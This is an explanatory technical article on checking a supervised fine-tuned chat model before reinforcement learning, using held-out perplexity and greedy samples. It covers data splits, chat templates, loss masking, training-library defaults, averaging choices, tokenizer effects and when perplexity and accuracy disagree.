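# Checking a supervised fine-tuned chat model with held-out perplexity and greedy samples

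## What the supervised warm-up does and why it is checked

A chat model is a language model that replies to a person's messages. Developers usually make one in three stages. First they train a neural network to continue text, most of it from the web. Then they fine-tune it on example conversations. Finally they improve its replies by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own replies and a numerical score for each one determines how the model changes. The middle stage is often called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or instruction tuning. This section calls it the supervised warm-up because it prepares the model for RL.

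Developers check the result of the warm-up before they use computing time on RL, and two of the available checks need very little of it. Held-out perplexity measures how well the model predicts conversations left out of its training. Greedy samples are the replies the model writes when it picks the most probable next token at every step.

### From text predictor to chat model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text of T tokens is the product of these steps:

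P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its next-token probabilities, so that it gives as much probability as possible to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, which is reasonable if the prompt is part of a list of questions. After the supervised warm-up, the model answers that the capital is Paris.

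The warm-up makes this change by training the model with the same objective as pretraining, but on demonstrations, which are example replies written by people or another model for the chat model to imitate. The model learns to predict each demonstration token by token from the conversation that precedes it. Developers usually exclude the user's tokens from the loss so that the model learns to write replies rather than predict what users ask. They also use a lower learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) than in pretraining, by one to two orders of magnitude according to Lambert.

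Each training signal in the warm-up concerns a single next token. The procedure doesn't compare replies or mark any as ones to avoid. RL works on complete replies and does both, which is the main reason developers rarely stop after the warm-up.

### The chat template

A language model receives a conversation as one flat sequence of tokens, so a chat template adds fixed markup to show who is speaking and where each turn starts and ends. In Lambert's example, which derives from an early OpenAI format, every message opens with a start marker and a role name and closes with an end marker. The three roles are system, for instructions from whoever operates the model (such as to answer in the style of a pirate); user, for the person's messages; and assistant, for the model's replies.

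To get a reply, the software formats the conversation so far in this markup and adds an opening marker for an assistant turn. The model continues from there until it produces the end-of-turn token, the special token that closes a reply. The model predicts this token like any other, so it has to learn from the demonstrations when a reply is complete. A model that has not learned this will run on past the end of its answer and may also write the user's next message.

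Templates differ between model families; the open models Zephyr and Tülu, for example, use different markers from the format above and from each other. If developers train a model on one template and run it with another, the model receives text formatted differently from its warm-up data, and its replies may be worse even if the demonstrations were good. The later training stages use the template too, so a mistake in it can carry through them before anyone notices.

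### Why there is something to choose

During the warm-up, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals. They also tend to run the warm-up several times with different settings, so they end up with many checkpoints and must pick one.

Lambert reports the training time and hardware for Olmo 3 Think 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The team tried four learning rates for the warm-up in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints. The final RL runs for the first release took about five days, and the team later continued the best of them for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. An undetected problem in the warm-up checkpoint can therefore waste weeks of work, so a check that takes minutes is worth running even if it catches only some faults.

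### What the later stages take from the warm-up

InstructGPT, the family of OpenAI models whose training method ChatGPT later followed, is the standard historical example. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3 and proceeded in three steps:

1. A team of about 40 contractors, the labellers, wrote demonstrations. The developers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these, using about 13,000 training prompts.
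2. For each of about 33,000 further prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine replies from best to worst. The developers used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single score. The difference between two scores represents the log-odds that a labeller would prefer one reply to the other.
3. The developers trained the fine-tuned model by RL on about 31,000 prompts, with the reward model supplying the score for each reply.

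Most obviously, RL starts from the warm-up model's weights. It begins with the replies that model already tends to write and makes the better ones more likely.

The replies that labellers compare come largely from the supervised warm-up model. In InstructGPT, most of the comparison data came from supervised models. The warm-up model's habits therefore limit which preferences labellers can express. If it never asks a user to clarify a confusing request, the rankings can't show that labellers would have preferred it to ask.

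The reward model often starts from the warm-up model too, which Lambert describes as the usual practice. InstructGPT's final reward model instead started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that the developers had fine-tuned on public question-answering and similar datasets. They used this model mostly for historical reasons, and Ouyang and colleagues found similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from the supervised model. This suggests that the reward model's starting point matters less than the other things the warm-up provides to later stages of training.

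The last item is the reference. A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a model that pursues its score without limit will find replies that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the warm-up model. Leaving aside an optional term that preserves skills from pretraining, the quantity that InstructGPT's RL stage maximised, averaged over prompts x and replies y, was

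r(x, y) − β log [ π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ]

Here r is the reward model's score, π_RL(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the reply, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the warm-up model gives to it. Averaged over the replies of the model in training, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The coefficient β, which was 0.02 in InstructGPT, sets the strength of the penalty. Correcting a fault in the warm-up model during RL also incurs this penalty, because it moves the model in training away from the warm-up model. However, Lambert notes that many recent recipes for reasoning models, such as Magistral and Skywork OR-1, omit the penalty to let the model explore further.

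### What has changed since 2022

The sequence of demonstrations, reward model and RL is now one recipe among many. A more recent design, which Xiaomi first documented for MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, begins with a general warm-up. The developers then train several specialist models, each for its own domain, with further demonstrations and extensive RL. To combine the specialists' skills in one model, the final stage has a single student model write replies and learn from the probabilities the specialists assign to the tokens in those replies. Lambert calls this stage multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, while DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten.

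The demonstrations have changed too. Labellers wrote most of the prompts and demonstrations for InstructGPT's warm-up. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million examples, most of them generated by other models. The reward also no longer has to come from a model of human preferences. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether code runs, and the result is the reward.

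With these changes, a fault in a general warm-up can reach every specialist that descends from it, which makes checking more important. But there are also more stages in which to repair the damage, and Lambert observes that models can recover from some noise in the warm-up data when several stages follow. He advises developers to care more about the whole sequence than about perfecting any one part.

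### Why the two checks are cheap

Perplexity can be computed from stored text, so no one has to write, rate or read anything new. Every token of a held-out conversation is already known, so a single forward pass (one run of the text through the network) gives the model's probability for each token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log of these probabilities.

Generating replies is slower, because the model must produce tokens one at a time. But a few dozen prompts are enough for a first look, and one person can read the results in a sitting. The example training script that accompanies Lambert's book prints replies to a fixed set of prompts every 50 training steps for this purpose. By contrast, Ouyang and colleagues had to recruit, screen and instruct a team of labellers for the main evaluation of InstructGPT.

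### Three meanings of a good warm-up

A developer who asks whether a warm-up went well may mean any of three things, and a checkpoint can do well on one and badly on another.

The narrowest check is held-out perplexity, which directly measures how well the model predicts demonstrations it was not trained on. Perplexity is computed on the demonstrators' own wording, so a model that assigns higher probability to different but equally good wording will score worse.

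Most people who ask the question probably want to know about reply quality, meaning whether the model's replies are good now. Reply quality is measured by judging what the model itself writes, using a group of people, a reward model, or a task score such as the share of problems solved. Greedy samples give limited evidence of it, with one reply per prompt.

A team about to start RL cares most about how well the model will perform afterwards, which is its RL potential. This is the hardest of the three to measure, because the only direct test is to run the RL. Good replies now may not be enough, because RL learns from differences in score between replies to the same prompt. If a model solves a problem on every attempt, or on none, there is no difference to learn from. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models train only on problems that the starting model solves between 20% and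 80% of the time.

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) disputes the assumption that, for reasoning tasks, a warm-up model's reply quality shows how well it will do after RL, and warns that gains from the warm-up may not carry over to the final model. According to the paper, much earlier work relied on this assumption, sometimes without stating it, and it has been used to justify having one team maximise the warm-up model's scores and leave RL to another. InstructGPT's developers had already treated reply quality and RL potential separately in practice. They compared their final models with one supervised model but started RL from another, and they selected the two by different measures.

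### Helpful and harmless

A chat model's replies are usually considered good if they are helpful and harmless. Both words are vague, so it helps to look at what the InstructGPT labellers saw when they judged the final models.

Under their instructions, a helpful reply follows the user's intention and helps the user solve the task. It is clear, does not ramble, and answers the question the user meant to ask even if the wording is wrong. When a request is too confusing to act on, a helpful reply asks for clarification.

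A harmless reply does not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, damage property or the environment, or harm institutions or resources on which human wellbeing depends. In practice, the labellers looked for problems such as abusive or denigrating language, sexual or violent content the user had not requested, bad real-world advice and the promotion of illegal activity. Truthfulness was a separate criterion that required a reply to be accurate and not misleading.

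The criteria can conflict, most plainly when a user asks for something dangerous. For the final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases. Labellers could choose a much more helpful reply if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the topic was not a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice. For the training data, however, they were told to put helpfulness first, so the reward model was trained on different priorities from those used in the final evaluation.

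Harmlessness was the harder of the two to judge from text alone. At first, labellers marked whether a reply was potentially harmful, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the reply. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the reply denigrates a protected class or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. The labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so even direct human judgment of reply quality is quite noisy.

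## How to measure perplexity on held-out dialogue

To measure held-out perplexity, a developer sets aside some conversations before training, formats them with the chat template and marks which tokens count. The developer then runs the checkpoint over the text and combines the probabilities of those tokens into one number. Choices in these steps can change the result as much as switching models would. In the example below, the same checkpoint has a perplexity of 2.86, 4.48 or 5.47 on two short replies, depending on those choices, so a perplexity means little without a record of how it was computed.

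### The formula

The held-out loss L is

L = − [ Σᵢ Σₜ m(i,t) × log p(x(i,t) | x(i,1), …, x(i,t−1)) ] / [ Σᵢ Σₜ m(i,t) ]

and the perplexity is exp(L).

The index i runs over the held-out dialogues, and t runs over the token positions in each one. The token at position t of dialogue i is x(i,t), and p(…) is the probability the checkpoint assigns to that token given all earlier tokens in the same dialogue. The logarithm is natural, so L is in nats per token (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The loss mask, m(i,t), is 1 if the token counts and 0 if it does not. The numerator therefore sums the log-probabilities of the tokens that count, and the denominator is the number of those tokens.

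The model predicts each token from the preceding tokens in the stored dialogue, even where it would have generated different ones. This is called teacher forcing, so the model generates no text during the measurement.

Researchers also use "perplexity" for the score another model gives to a chat model's generated replies. *Ask a Local* (2025), for example, compares the perplexities that several specialised models give to the words of an answer to detect hallucinations. This score reflects how predictable the text is to the scoring model, so dull or repetitive text can have very low perplexity. Held-out perplexity instead measures how well the checkpoint predicts text written by the demonstrator.

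### Splitting the data

If the held-out dialogues resemble the training dialogues too closely, the model can predict them from memory and the perplexity will be too low. This usually happens when the data is split by individual example rather than by person or conversation. Someone who uses a chat model for work may send the same long instruction a hundred times with a different document attached, and a random split would put some of those prompts in both the training and held-out sets.

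For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues split their data into training, validation and test sets by user ID, so no user in the training set appeared in the other two. They also removed prompts that shared a long common prefix with another prompt and kept at most 200 prompts per user. A prefix check takes little compute, but it misses prompts that differ only in their opening words, so it helps to also search the prompts and replies for long runs of words that occur in both the training and held-out data. If another model wrote the demonstrations, there may be no user IDs, and the developer can group examples by seed prompt or source document instead.

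All the turns of a conversation need to stay on the same side of the split. Lambert describes a common practice of unrolling an N-turn conversation into N training examples, each ending with a different assistant reply. Splitting the conversations before unrolling them prevents a reply that the model learned to write in one example from reappearing as context in a held-out example.

Training software won't necessarily hold out a validation set or split the data by user. In *Arguments*, the reference page for the widely used open-source training tool LLaMA-Factory, the validation set is a fraction of the training data that the developer specifies, and the default is zero. A fraction doesn't specify which users' conversations to hold out, so a developer who wants to split by user has to prepare a separate file.

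The validation set is for choosing a checkpoint, and the test set is for reporting its perplexity. When a developer picks the best of many checkpoints on one set of dialogues, its perplexity on that set will be slightly too low, because the checkpoint was probably a little lucky on those dialogues. Perplexity on the test set is a fair figure if the developer didn't use that set to choose the checkpoint.

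### Applying the template and the mask

The held-out dialogues need the same chat template as the training data. The developer then masks every token that is not part of an assistant reply. In much of the common software, this means replacing the token's label (the correct answer for that position) with −100, which the loss function ignores. As Raschka explains in *why prompt templates matter*, masked prompt tokens stay in the input, so the model still reads the user's question before it predicts the reply.

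Some of the markup around a reply should be masked too. At deployment, the software inserts the header that opens an assistant turn, so the model never has to produce it. Many templates also add a line break after the end-of-turn token, when generation has already stopped. These tokens are almost perfectly predictable, so counting them lowers the perplexity. For example, a 10-token reply with a total loss of 20 nats has a loss of 2 nats per token and a perplexity of 7.39. Including three markup tokens with roughly zero loss reduces these to 1.54 and 4.66. The effect is much smaller on long replies, so it is easy to overlook in an average.

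Perplexity should include the end-of-turn token, because the model has to produce it and a reply that never stops is a serious fault. Some templates make this difficult, so Hugging Face distributes corrected versions. Its *TRL documentation* describes a correction for one of the Cohere models that moves the end-of-turn token inside the part of the template marked as assistant output, so that the mask keeps it. The loss on this token is also worth reporting separately, since one token per reply hardly affects the overall average.

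Perplexity can cover every assistant turn or only the last. With most templates, scoring all the assistant turns in one pass gives the same result as splitting the conversation into one example per reply, each with the turns before it, because each prediction depends only on earlier tokens. Scoring only the last turn of each conversation measures something different because it omits the earlier replies, where the model has less context.

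Reasoning models are an exception. One example is GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI whose replies can include reasoning before the answer. When XTuner, another training tool, formats conversations for GPT-OSS, it deletes the reasoning from every assistant turn except the last, according to its *Chat Template Description*. If a developer scored all the turns in one pass, the earlier answers would appear without the reasoning that led to them. To score such data fully, the developer has to split each conversation into copies that each end at a different reply, so that every reply comes last once, with its reasoning included.

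### What training libraries do by default

Many developers simply take the evaluation loss that their training software logs, which normally follows the same masking settings as the training. Those settings vary:

- TRL, Hugging Face's library for this kind of training, bases its choice on how the developer stores the data. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, which documents version 1.12, it scores the full sequence, including the user's words, if each example is a single list of messages. If the prompt and the completion are in separate fields, it scores only the completion. An option called assistant_only_loss restricts the loss to assistant turns in conversational data, but it is off by default.
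- LLaMA-Factory masks prompts and scores all the assistant turns.
- Levanter, a training library documented in Levanter's *Dataset Format Reference*, also masks user turns.
- XTuner scores only the last assistant message in its GPT-OSS format.
- Axolotl trained on only the last message by default in an older edition of its documentation, Axolotl's *Conversation*, unless the developer listed the assistant among the roles to train on.

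Two teams can run the same checkpoint on the same dialogues and report quite different evaluation losses if their loss masks differ. It is safest to use one evaluation mask for every checkpoint, whatever mask each was trained with.

By default, TRL cuts every sequence at 1,024 tokens and keeps the beginning, while LLaMA-Factory cuts at 2,048. In a long dialogue, this removes the later replies and their end-of-turn tokens. Both libraries can also pack several dialogues into one sequence to save computing time. TRL packs the evaluation data whenever it packs the training data, unless the developer sets otherwise. With packing, tokens from one dialogue can attend to another, so an unrelated conversation becomes part of the context unless the software blocks this. LLaMA-Factory has an option to prevent this, but it is off by default. Held-out sets are usually small enough that a developer can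 switch packing off and raise the length limit.

A mask can be wrong even when the settings look right. TRL's assistant-only option depends on special markers in the chat template. The library adds them automatically for known model families, but Hugging Face advises users of other models to check the template themselves. Maintained libraries have also had masking bugs. The release notes in Axolotl's *A Free and Open Source LLM Fine-tuning Framework* list a June 2026 fix to assistant-only masking for multimodal models, which take images or sound as well as text.

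The best way to check the mask is to turn the scored tokens of an example back into text and read them, as a reply in the forum thread *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True* recommends. This takes a few minutes. The text should contain only the assistant's words and end-of-turn tokens. Any system or user text means the mask is wrong.

### Scoring the tokens

The developer runs each dialogue through the model once, with dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training) disabled. The output at each position gives probabilities for the next token, so the code has to compare it with the token one place to the right. Many libraries make this shift internally, in which case the developer passes the same sequence as both input and labels.

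If a dialogue is too long for the model's context window, the developer must decide how much earlier text each token gets. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* shows how this choice affects perplexity, using Wikipedia articles and GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model with a 1,024-token context window. When the code cut the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, the perplexity was 19.44. When it moved the window forward 512 tokens at a time and scored only the new ones, so that almost every token had at least 512 before it, the perplexity fell to 16.44. Modern context windows hold most chats whole, but cutting dialogues into blocks can still inflate perplexity.

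The code in that example subtracts one from each sequence's token count because the model has no earlier tokens from which to predict the first one. Chat data does not need this subtraction because the mask has already removed the first token. Subtracting one would give short replies slightly too little weight.

Saving the log-probability of every scored token, along with its dialogue, source, turn and position, lets the developer calculate any average or breakdown later without running the model again.

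### Averaging

Suppose the held-out set has two replies. Reply A has 10 tokens and a total loss of 20 nats, or 2 nats per token. Reply B has 190 tokens and a total loss of 190 nats, or 1 nat per token. The prompts contain another 100 tokens, each with a loss of 3 nats.

| What the average covers | Calculation | Loss (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply tokens | (20 + 190) / (10 + 190) | 1.05 | 2.86 |
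| Replies, each with equal weight | (2 + 1) / 2 | 1.50 | 4.48 |
| Reply and prompt tokens | (210 + 300) / (200 + 100) | 1.70 | 5.47 |

The model is the same in every row. Including the prompts nearly doubles the perplexity, although perplexity on the prompts doesn't measure how well the model predicts replies.

The token mean follows the formula above and is close to what training minimises, so it is the better headline figure. But reply B supplies 95% of the tokens, so the short reply barely affects it. The reply mean weights both replies equally, which may suit a product where most answers are short. The two means can disagree about which checkpoint is better. If a second checkpoint had a total loss of 10 nats on reply A and 209 on reply B, its token mean (1.095) would be worse than the first checkpoint's, but its reply mean (1.05) would be better.

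Some scripts mix the two by accident. They calculate a token mean for each batch of dialogues and then average the batches. With one reply per batch, the example gives 1.50, and with both replies in one batch it gives 1.05, so the result depends on batch size, which should only affect speed. Hugging Face's example code avoids this by multiplying each mean by its token count before adding it to the others. Averaging must also come before the exponential. The perplexities of the two replies are 7.39 and 2.72, and their average, 5.05, matches none of the figures in the table.

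### Comparing models with different tokenizers

Checkpoints from the same warm-up share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so their perplexities are comparable. This is usually not true of models from different families, because their tokenizers differ. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary tends to cut the same text into fewer tokens, each of which carries more information and is harder to predict.

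In the example, the tokenizer splits the two replies into 200 tokens, and the model's total loss on them is 210 nats. Suppose another model has the same total loss on the same text, but its tokenizer splits the text into 160 tokens. Both models assign the text the same probability, but the second has a loss of 1.31 nats per token and a perplexity of 3.72, compared with 2.86 for the first. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) describes this as a bias against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences.

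The common remedy is to divide by the number of bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion to bits per byte as

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (loss in nats per token / ln 2)

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. If the two replies take up 800 bytes, both models get 210 / (800 × 0.693) = 0.38 bits per byte. Some papers instead report byte-level perplexity, which *zip2zip* (2025) defines as the ordinary perplexity raised to the power of one over the number of bytes per token. Here that is 2.86 to the power of ¼, or 1.30.

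For chat models, the loss in nats and the byte count should both cover only the visible text of the replies. Each model family has its own end-of-turn token, which corresponds to no bytes of that text, so its loss is best reported separately.

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) classes as a myth the claim that bits per byte is independent of the tokenizer, and quotes several publications that make it. One reason for caution is that a model can spell the same text with several different token sequences, but the usual calculation counts only the probability of the tokenizer's standard one. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) also points out that the same content can need different numbers of bytes in different scripts. A Cyrillic letter takes two bytes in UTF-8, while an unaccented Latin letter takes one. The extra bytes lower the average even if the model knows the language no better.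 Bits per byte is therefore reasonable for comparing two models on the same dialogues, but it is poor evidence that one model handles Russian better than English.

### How certain is a difference between checkpoints?

Two checkpoints may differ by 0.02 nats per token, or about 2% in perplexity. To find out whether this could be chance, the developer should run both on the same dialogues and compare their losses on each one. Some dialogues are much harder to predict than others, but this variation largely cancels out when the comparison is made within each dialogue. Suppose one checkpoint has losses of 0.60, 1.00 and 1.60 on three dialogues and another has 0.57, 0.98 and 1.56. The losses vary by as much as a nat between dialogues, but the second checkpoint is better by 0.02 to 0.04 on every dialogue.

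Let s₁(i) and s₂(i) be the total nats that the two checkpoints spend on dialogue i, and n(i) the number of scored tokens in it. The difference in loss is

d = Σᵢ [ s₁(i) − s₂(i) ] / Σᵢ n(i)

and exp(d) is the ratio of the two perplexities. A bootstrap gives the uncertainty. The developer draws dialogues at random from the held-out set, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new set has as many dialogues as the original. After calculating d for this set, the developer repeats the process several thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the range excludes zero, the difference is unlikely to come only from which dialogues happened to be in the set. All this uses the saved totals and takes seconds.

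Resampling must draw whole dialogues, because the tokens within a dialogue are not independent. If the model is unfamiliar with a conversation's topic, hundreds of its tokens may have high loss together. Treating 200,000 tokens from 1,000 dialogues as 200,000 separate observations would give a range that is far too narrow. If a few users contributed many dialogues each, it is better to draw users.

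The bootstrap accounts only for variation from the choice of dialogues. Training again with the same settings but a different random seed would give a slightly different checkpoint, and measuring how much this changes the perplexity would require more training runs.

### Breaking the result down

A single average can hide opposite changes in different parts of the data. It is usually most useful to break the results down by source, such as everyday chat, code and mathematics, because the overall figure depends on how much of each the held-out set contains. LLaMA-Factory pools all the evaluation sets into one loss unless the developer asks for separate losses. TRL accepts several named evaluation sets.

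Recording the turn number also helps, because later replies have more conversation to draw on and a fault in how the template joins turns may affect only these replies. Position within the reply matters too, because perplexity is often higher on early tokens. *Ask a Local* left out up to five tokens at the start of each question for this reason when it calculated its scaling. A developer could group the tokens of each reply into, say, the first 10, the next 40 and the rest, with the end-of-turn token on its own.

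Every line of such a breakdown needs its token and dialogue counts. A striking figure for tenth turns may come from only four conversations.

### Faults that give an implausible number

The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which means the model predicted every token with certainty. A model that guessed evenly among 100,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 100,000. Most mistakes in measuring perplexity produce values that are more plausible than these extremes.

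A number that is too low may have one of these causes:

- Held-out dialogues, or close copies of them, are in the training data.
- The average includes padding, the filler that brings sequences in a batch to equal length, or the predictable markup around replies.
- The code calculated the loss in nats but raised 2 to that power instead of e. A loss of 1.05 then gives 2.07 instead of 2.86.
- The model can see the token it is supposed to predict, for example because the code omitted the one-place shift in training as well as in the measurement. The model then learns to copy its input, and the loss falls towards zero.

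A number that is too high often comes from the opposite kind of mistake:

- The average includes the user's messages.
- The template differs from the one in training, or the tokenizer has broken its special markers into ordinary characters.
- The developer shifted the labels by one place and the library did so again, so the code scores each prediction against the wrong token.
- The code cut dialogues into blocks, and many replies lost the question they answer.
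- The code took the exponential of the total loss, not the average. For the two replies above, that gives a number with 92 digits.

Padding can also cause an error that hardly changes the average. If a tokenizer has no padding token, TRL uses the end-of-sequence token instead, and in many chat templates this is also the end-of-turn token. Code that masks every occurrence of the padding token will then mask the real ends of replies too, so the perplexity won't measure how well the model predicts where a reply should end.

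The logged loss may also differ from the negative log-probability, in which case its exponential is not a perplexity. TRL offers an alternative loss called Dynamic Fine-Tuning. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, TRL adds a small term to the training loss to spread the work evenly.

Two quick tests catch many of these faults. The first is to run the base model on the same tokens with the same mask. The warm-up checkpoint should predict the demonstrations better than the base model does, and if it doesn't, it is better to check the measurement before the training. The second is to swap the replies between dialogues, so that each reply follows a question from another dialogue. The loss should rise clearly, and if it stays the same, the model is probably not receiving the conversation.

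## What the perplexity of a chat model tells you

A checkpoint with a perplexity of 2.86 has the same average loss as a model that always spreads its probability evenly over 2.86 tokens, including the one the demonstrator wrote. Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable, because the demonstrators could have worded their replies differently. The rest comes from the model's errors in predicting how they write. Perplexity combines the two, so you can't judge a checkpoint's quality well from a single value. The difference in perplexity between two checkpoints on the same text is easier to interpret.

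### Entropy and divergence

Take one point in a held-out reply. Let p(w) be the probability that a demonstrator would write token w there, and q(w) the probability that the model assigns to it. The expected loss is the average of −log q(w), weighted by how often demonstrators write each token. Adding and subtracting log p(w) splits it into two terms:

− Σ p(w) log q(w) = − Σ p(w) log p(w) + Σ p(w) log [ p(w) / q(w) ]

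The first term on the right is the entropy of the demonstrators' next token. The second is the KL divergence between the demonstrators and the model, the same kind of measure that InstructGPT's developers used as a penalty during RL. It is zero if the two distributions agree and positive if they differ. This follows from the fact that log z is never greater than z − 1, which means that Σ p log(q/p) is at most Σ p (q/p − 1), and this sum cannot exceed zero. The divergence is the negative of the first sum, so it can't be negative. Averaging over all the scored tokens gives

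expected held-out loss = entropy of the demonstrators' replies + the model's divergence from them

Training changes only q, which does not appear in the entropy. A model's expected loss cannot fall below the entropy, and equals it only when the model matches the demonstrators' distribution exactly. Likewise, *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) shows that, for language models in general, the best solution to this training objective is the true distribution of next words. By this measure, the ideal warm-up model writes everything the demonstrators would, including their careless replies, in the same proportions.

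Suppose that half the demonstrators' replies to simple requests open with "Sure" and half with "Certainly". The ideal model gives each word 50% and has an expected loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, all of it entropy in the demonstrators' choice of word. A model that gives "Sure" 99% and "Certainly" 1% has an expected loss of ½ × 0.01 + ½ × 4.61 = 2.31 nats, so its perplexity on this word is 10, compared with 2 for the ideal model. But its greedy replies open with "Sure", which is as good an opening as "Certainly". You would have to draw random samples to notice that "Certainly" had almost disappeared.

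A loss of 0.69 nats, the same as the ideal model's on the opening word, can also come entirely from the model's error. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) uses a well-known test sentence in which city councillors refuse protesters a permit because "they feared violence". People asked who feared violence are sure it was the councillors, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model that can't tell which group "they" refers to and gives each a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 nats, all of it divergence.

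### Why nobody knows the size of the entropy

Arora and Goyal point out that you can't tell from the text alone how much of a loss is entropy. A held-out conversation contains one continuation at each point, while the entropy depends on all the continuations people might have written. A developer could estimate the entropy of the opening words by asking many demonstrators to answer the same prompt and counting the words they start with, but after a few words the replies diverge and almost every context occurs only once.

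The held-out loss gives an upper limit on the entropy of human text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) notes that a model's loss on human text is never below the entropy of that text in expectation, and that the limit gets tighter as the model improves. But the gap between the loss and the entropy is the divergence, which is unknown. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) also treats this gap as unknown and gives only a bound on it, ε.

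With enough training runs, researchers can estimate the entropy by extrapolation. Arora and Goyal quote a formula fitted to the Chinchilla models, a 2022 family from DeepMind:

loss = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens. Arora and Goyal interpret the constant, 1.61, as the entropy of the text, assuming that a model would learn the distribution perfectly if N and D grew without limit. The value holds only for that architecture, training method and tokenizer. A small change in loss can be a large change in what the model still gets wrong. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.11. Increasing both tenfold reduces the loss by only 12%, to 1.86, but halves the part above the constant, from 0.50 to 0.25.

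A chat developer rarely has the series of runs needed to fit such a curve, and the entropy differs between datasets. A team wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations. If a single model had written them at a low temperature, the replies would probably have been more uniform and easier to predict. A checkpoint trained and tested on those replies could then have a much lower perplexity without answering any better.

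Two checkpoints tested on the same dialogues have the same entropy term, so the difference in their expected losses is exactly the difference in their divergences. The percentage change in loss doesn't give the percentage change in divergence, which also depends on the entropy. For example, when the loss falls from 1.05 to 1.00, the divergence halves if the entropy is 0.95 but falls by only about 6% if the entropy is 0.20.

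### When perplexity and accuracy disagree

Even in a fair comparison, the checkpoint with the lower perplexity can make more mistakes. In the table below, two checkpoints predict the same ten tokens, and a prediction counts as right if the checkpoint gives the demonstrator's token the highest probability.

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions | 6, each with probability 0.7 | 9, each with probability 0.95 |
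| Wrong predictions (probability of the demonstrator's token) | 4, each 0.3 | 1, at 0.001 |
| Total loss (nats) | 6.96 | 7.37 |
| Perplexity | 2.00 | 2.09 |

If a developer moved from A to B, loss and accuracy would rise together. B's one mistake adds 6.91 nats of loss, which is 94% of its total and almost as much as A's loss on all ten tokens. If B had given that token a probability of 0.01, its perplexity would have been 1.66, well below A's. The ranking depends on the probability B gave to a token that it got wrong in either case.

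Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, work out how much extra accuracy a more confident model needs. They consider a model that chooses between two options, always gives its choice the same probability c, and is right a fraction a of the time. Its average loss is

L = − a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c)

A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 60% has a loss of 0.592. The formula gives the accuracy that a more confident model would need for the same loss:

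| Confidence | Accuracy needed for a loss of 0.592 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 73.4% |
| 95% | 81.6% |
| 99% | 87.3% |

The original model was too cautious, so a model with 80% confidence can match its perplexity while being less accurate. At 99% confidence, a model must be more accurate than the original to match it, and one that is right 85% of the time will have a higher perplexity. As confidence approaches 100%, the accuracy needed to match the original also approaches 100%.

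No real model has the same confidence everywhere, so Veličković and colleagues also tested the idea on checkpoints of a small model. They trained it to detect whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, using strings of up to 16 bits, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94, so lower loss nearly always meant higher accuracy. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities. That checkpoint was also among the most confident, with one of the lowest entropies. This toy task has a single right answer, while most points in a conversation have several, but the result is still a reason to trust perplexity less on dialogues that differ from the training data.

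Averaging can also hide one important error in a long reply. Suppose a checkpoint assigns a probability of only 0.001 to the correct dose in a 300-token medical answer. That token adds 6.91 nats to the total loss but only 0.023 to the average, about as much as a small difference between two good checkpoints.

Veličković and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for a wide class of Transformers. If such a model copies an endless sequence of bits with certainty, it must copy some other long sequences wrongly while its average loss on them approaches zero. Changing one bit in a long input barely changes the model's predictions, so it reproduces the original bit, and the loss from that error is averaged over more and more tokens. They also asked Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, to copy strings of 0s and strings of 0s that ended in a 1. As the strings got longer, the model became very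 unlikely to copy the final 1, but its average losses on the two kinds of string moved closer together. The pattern was noisy, partly because the model sometimes tried to end its reply early.

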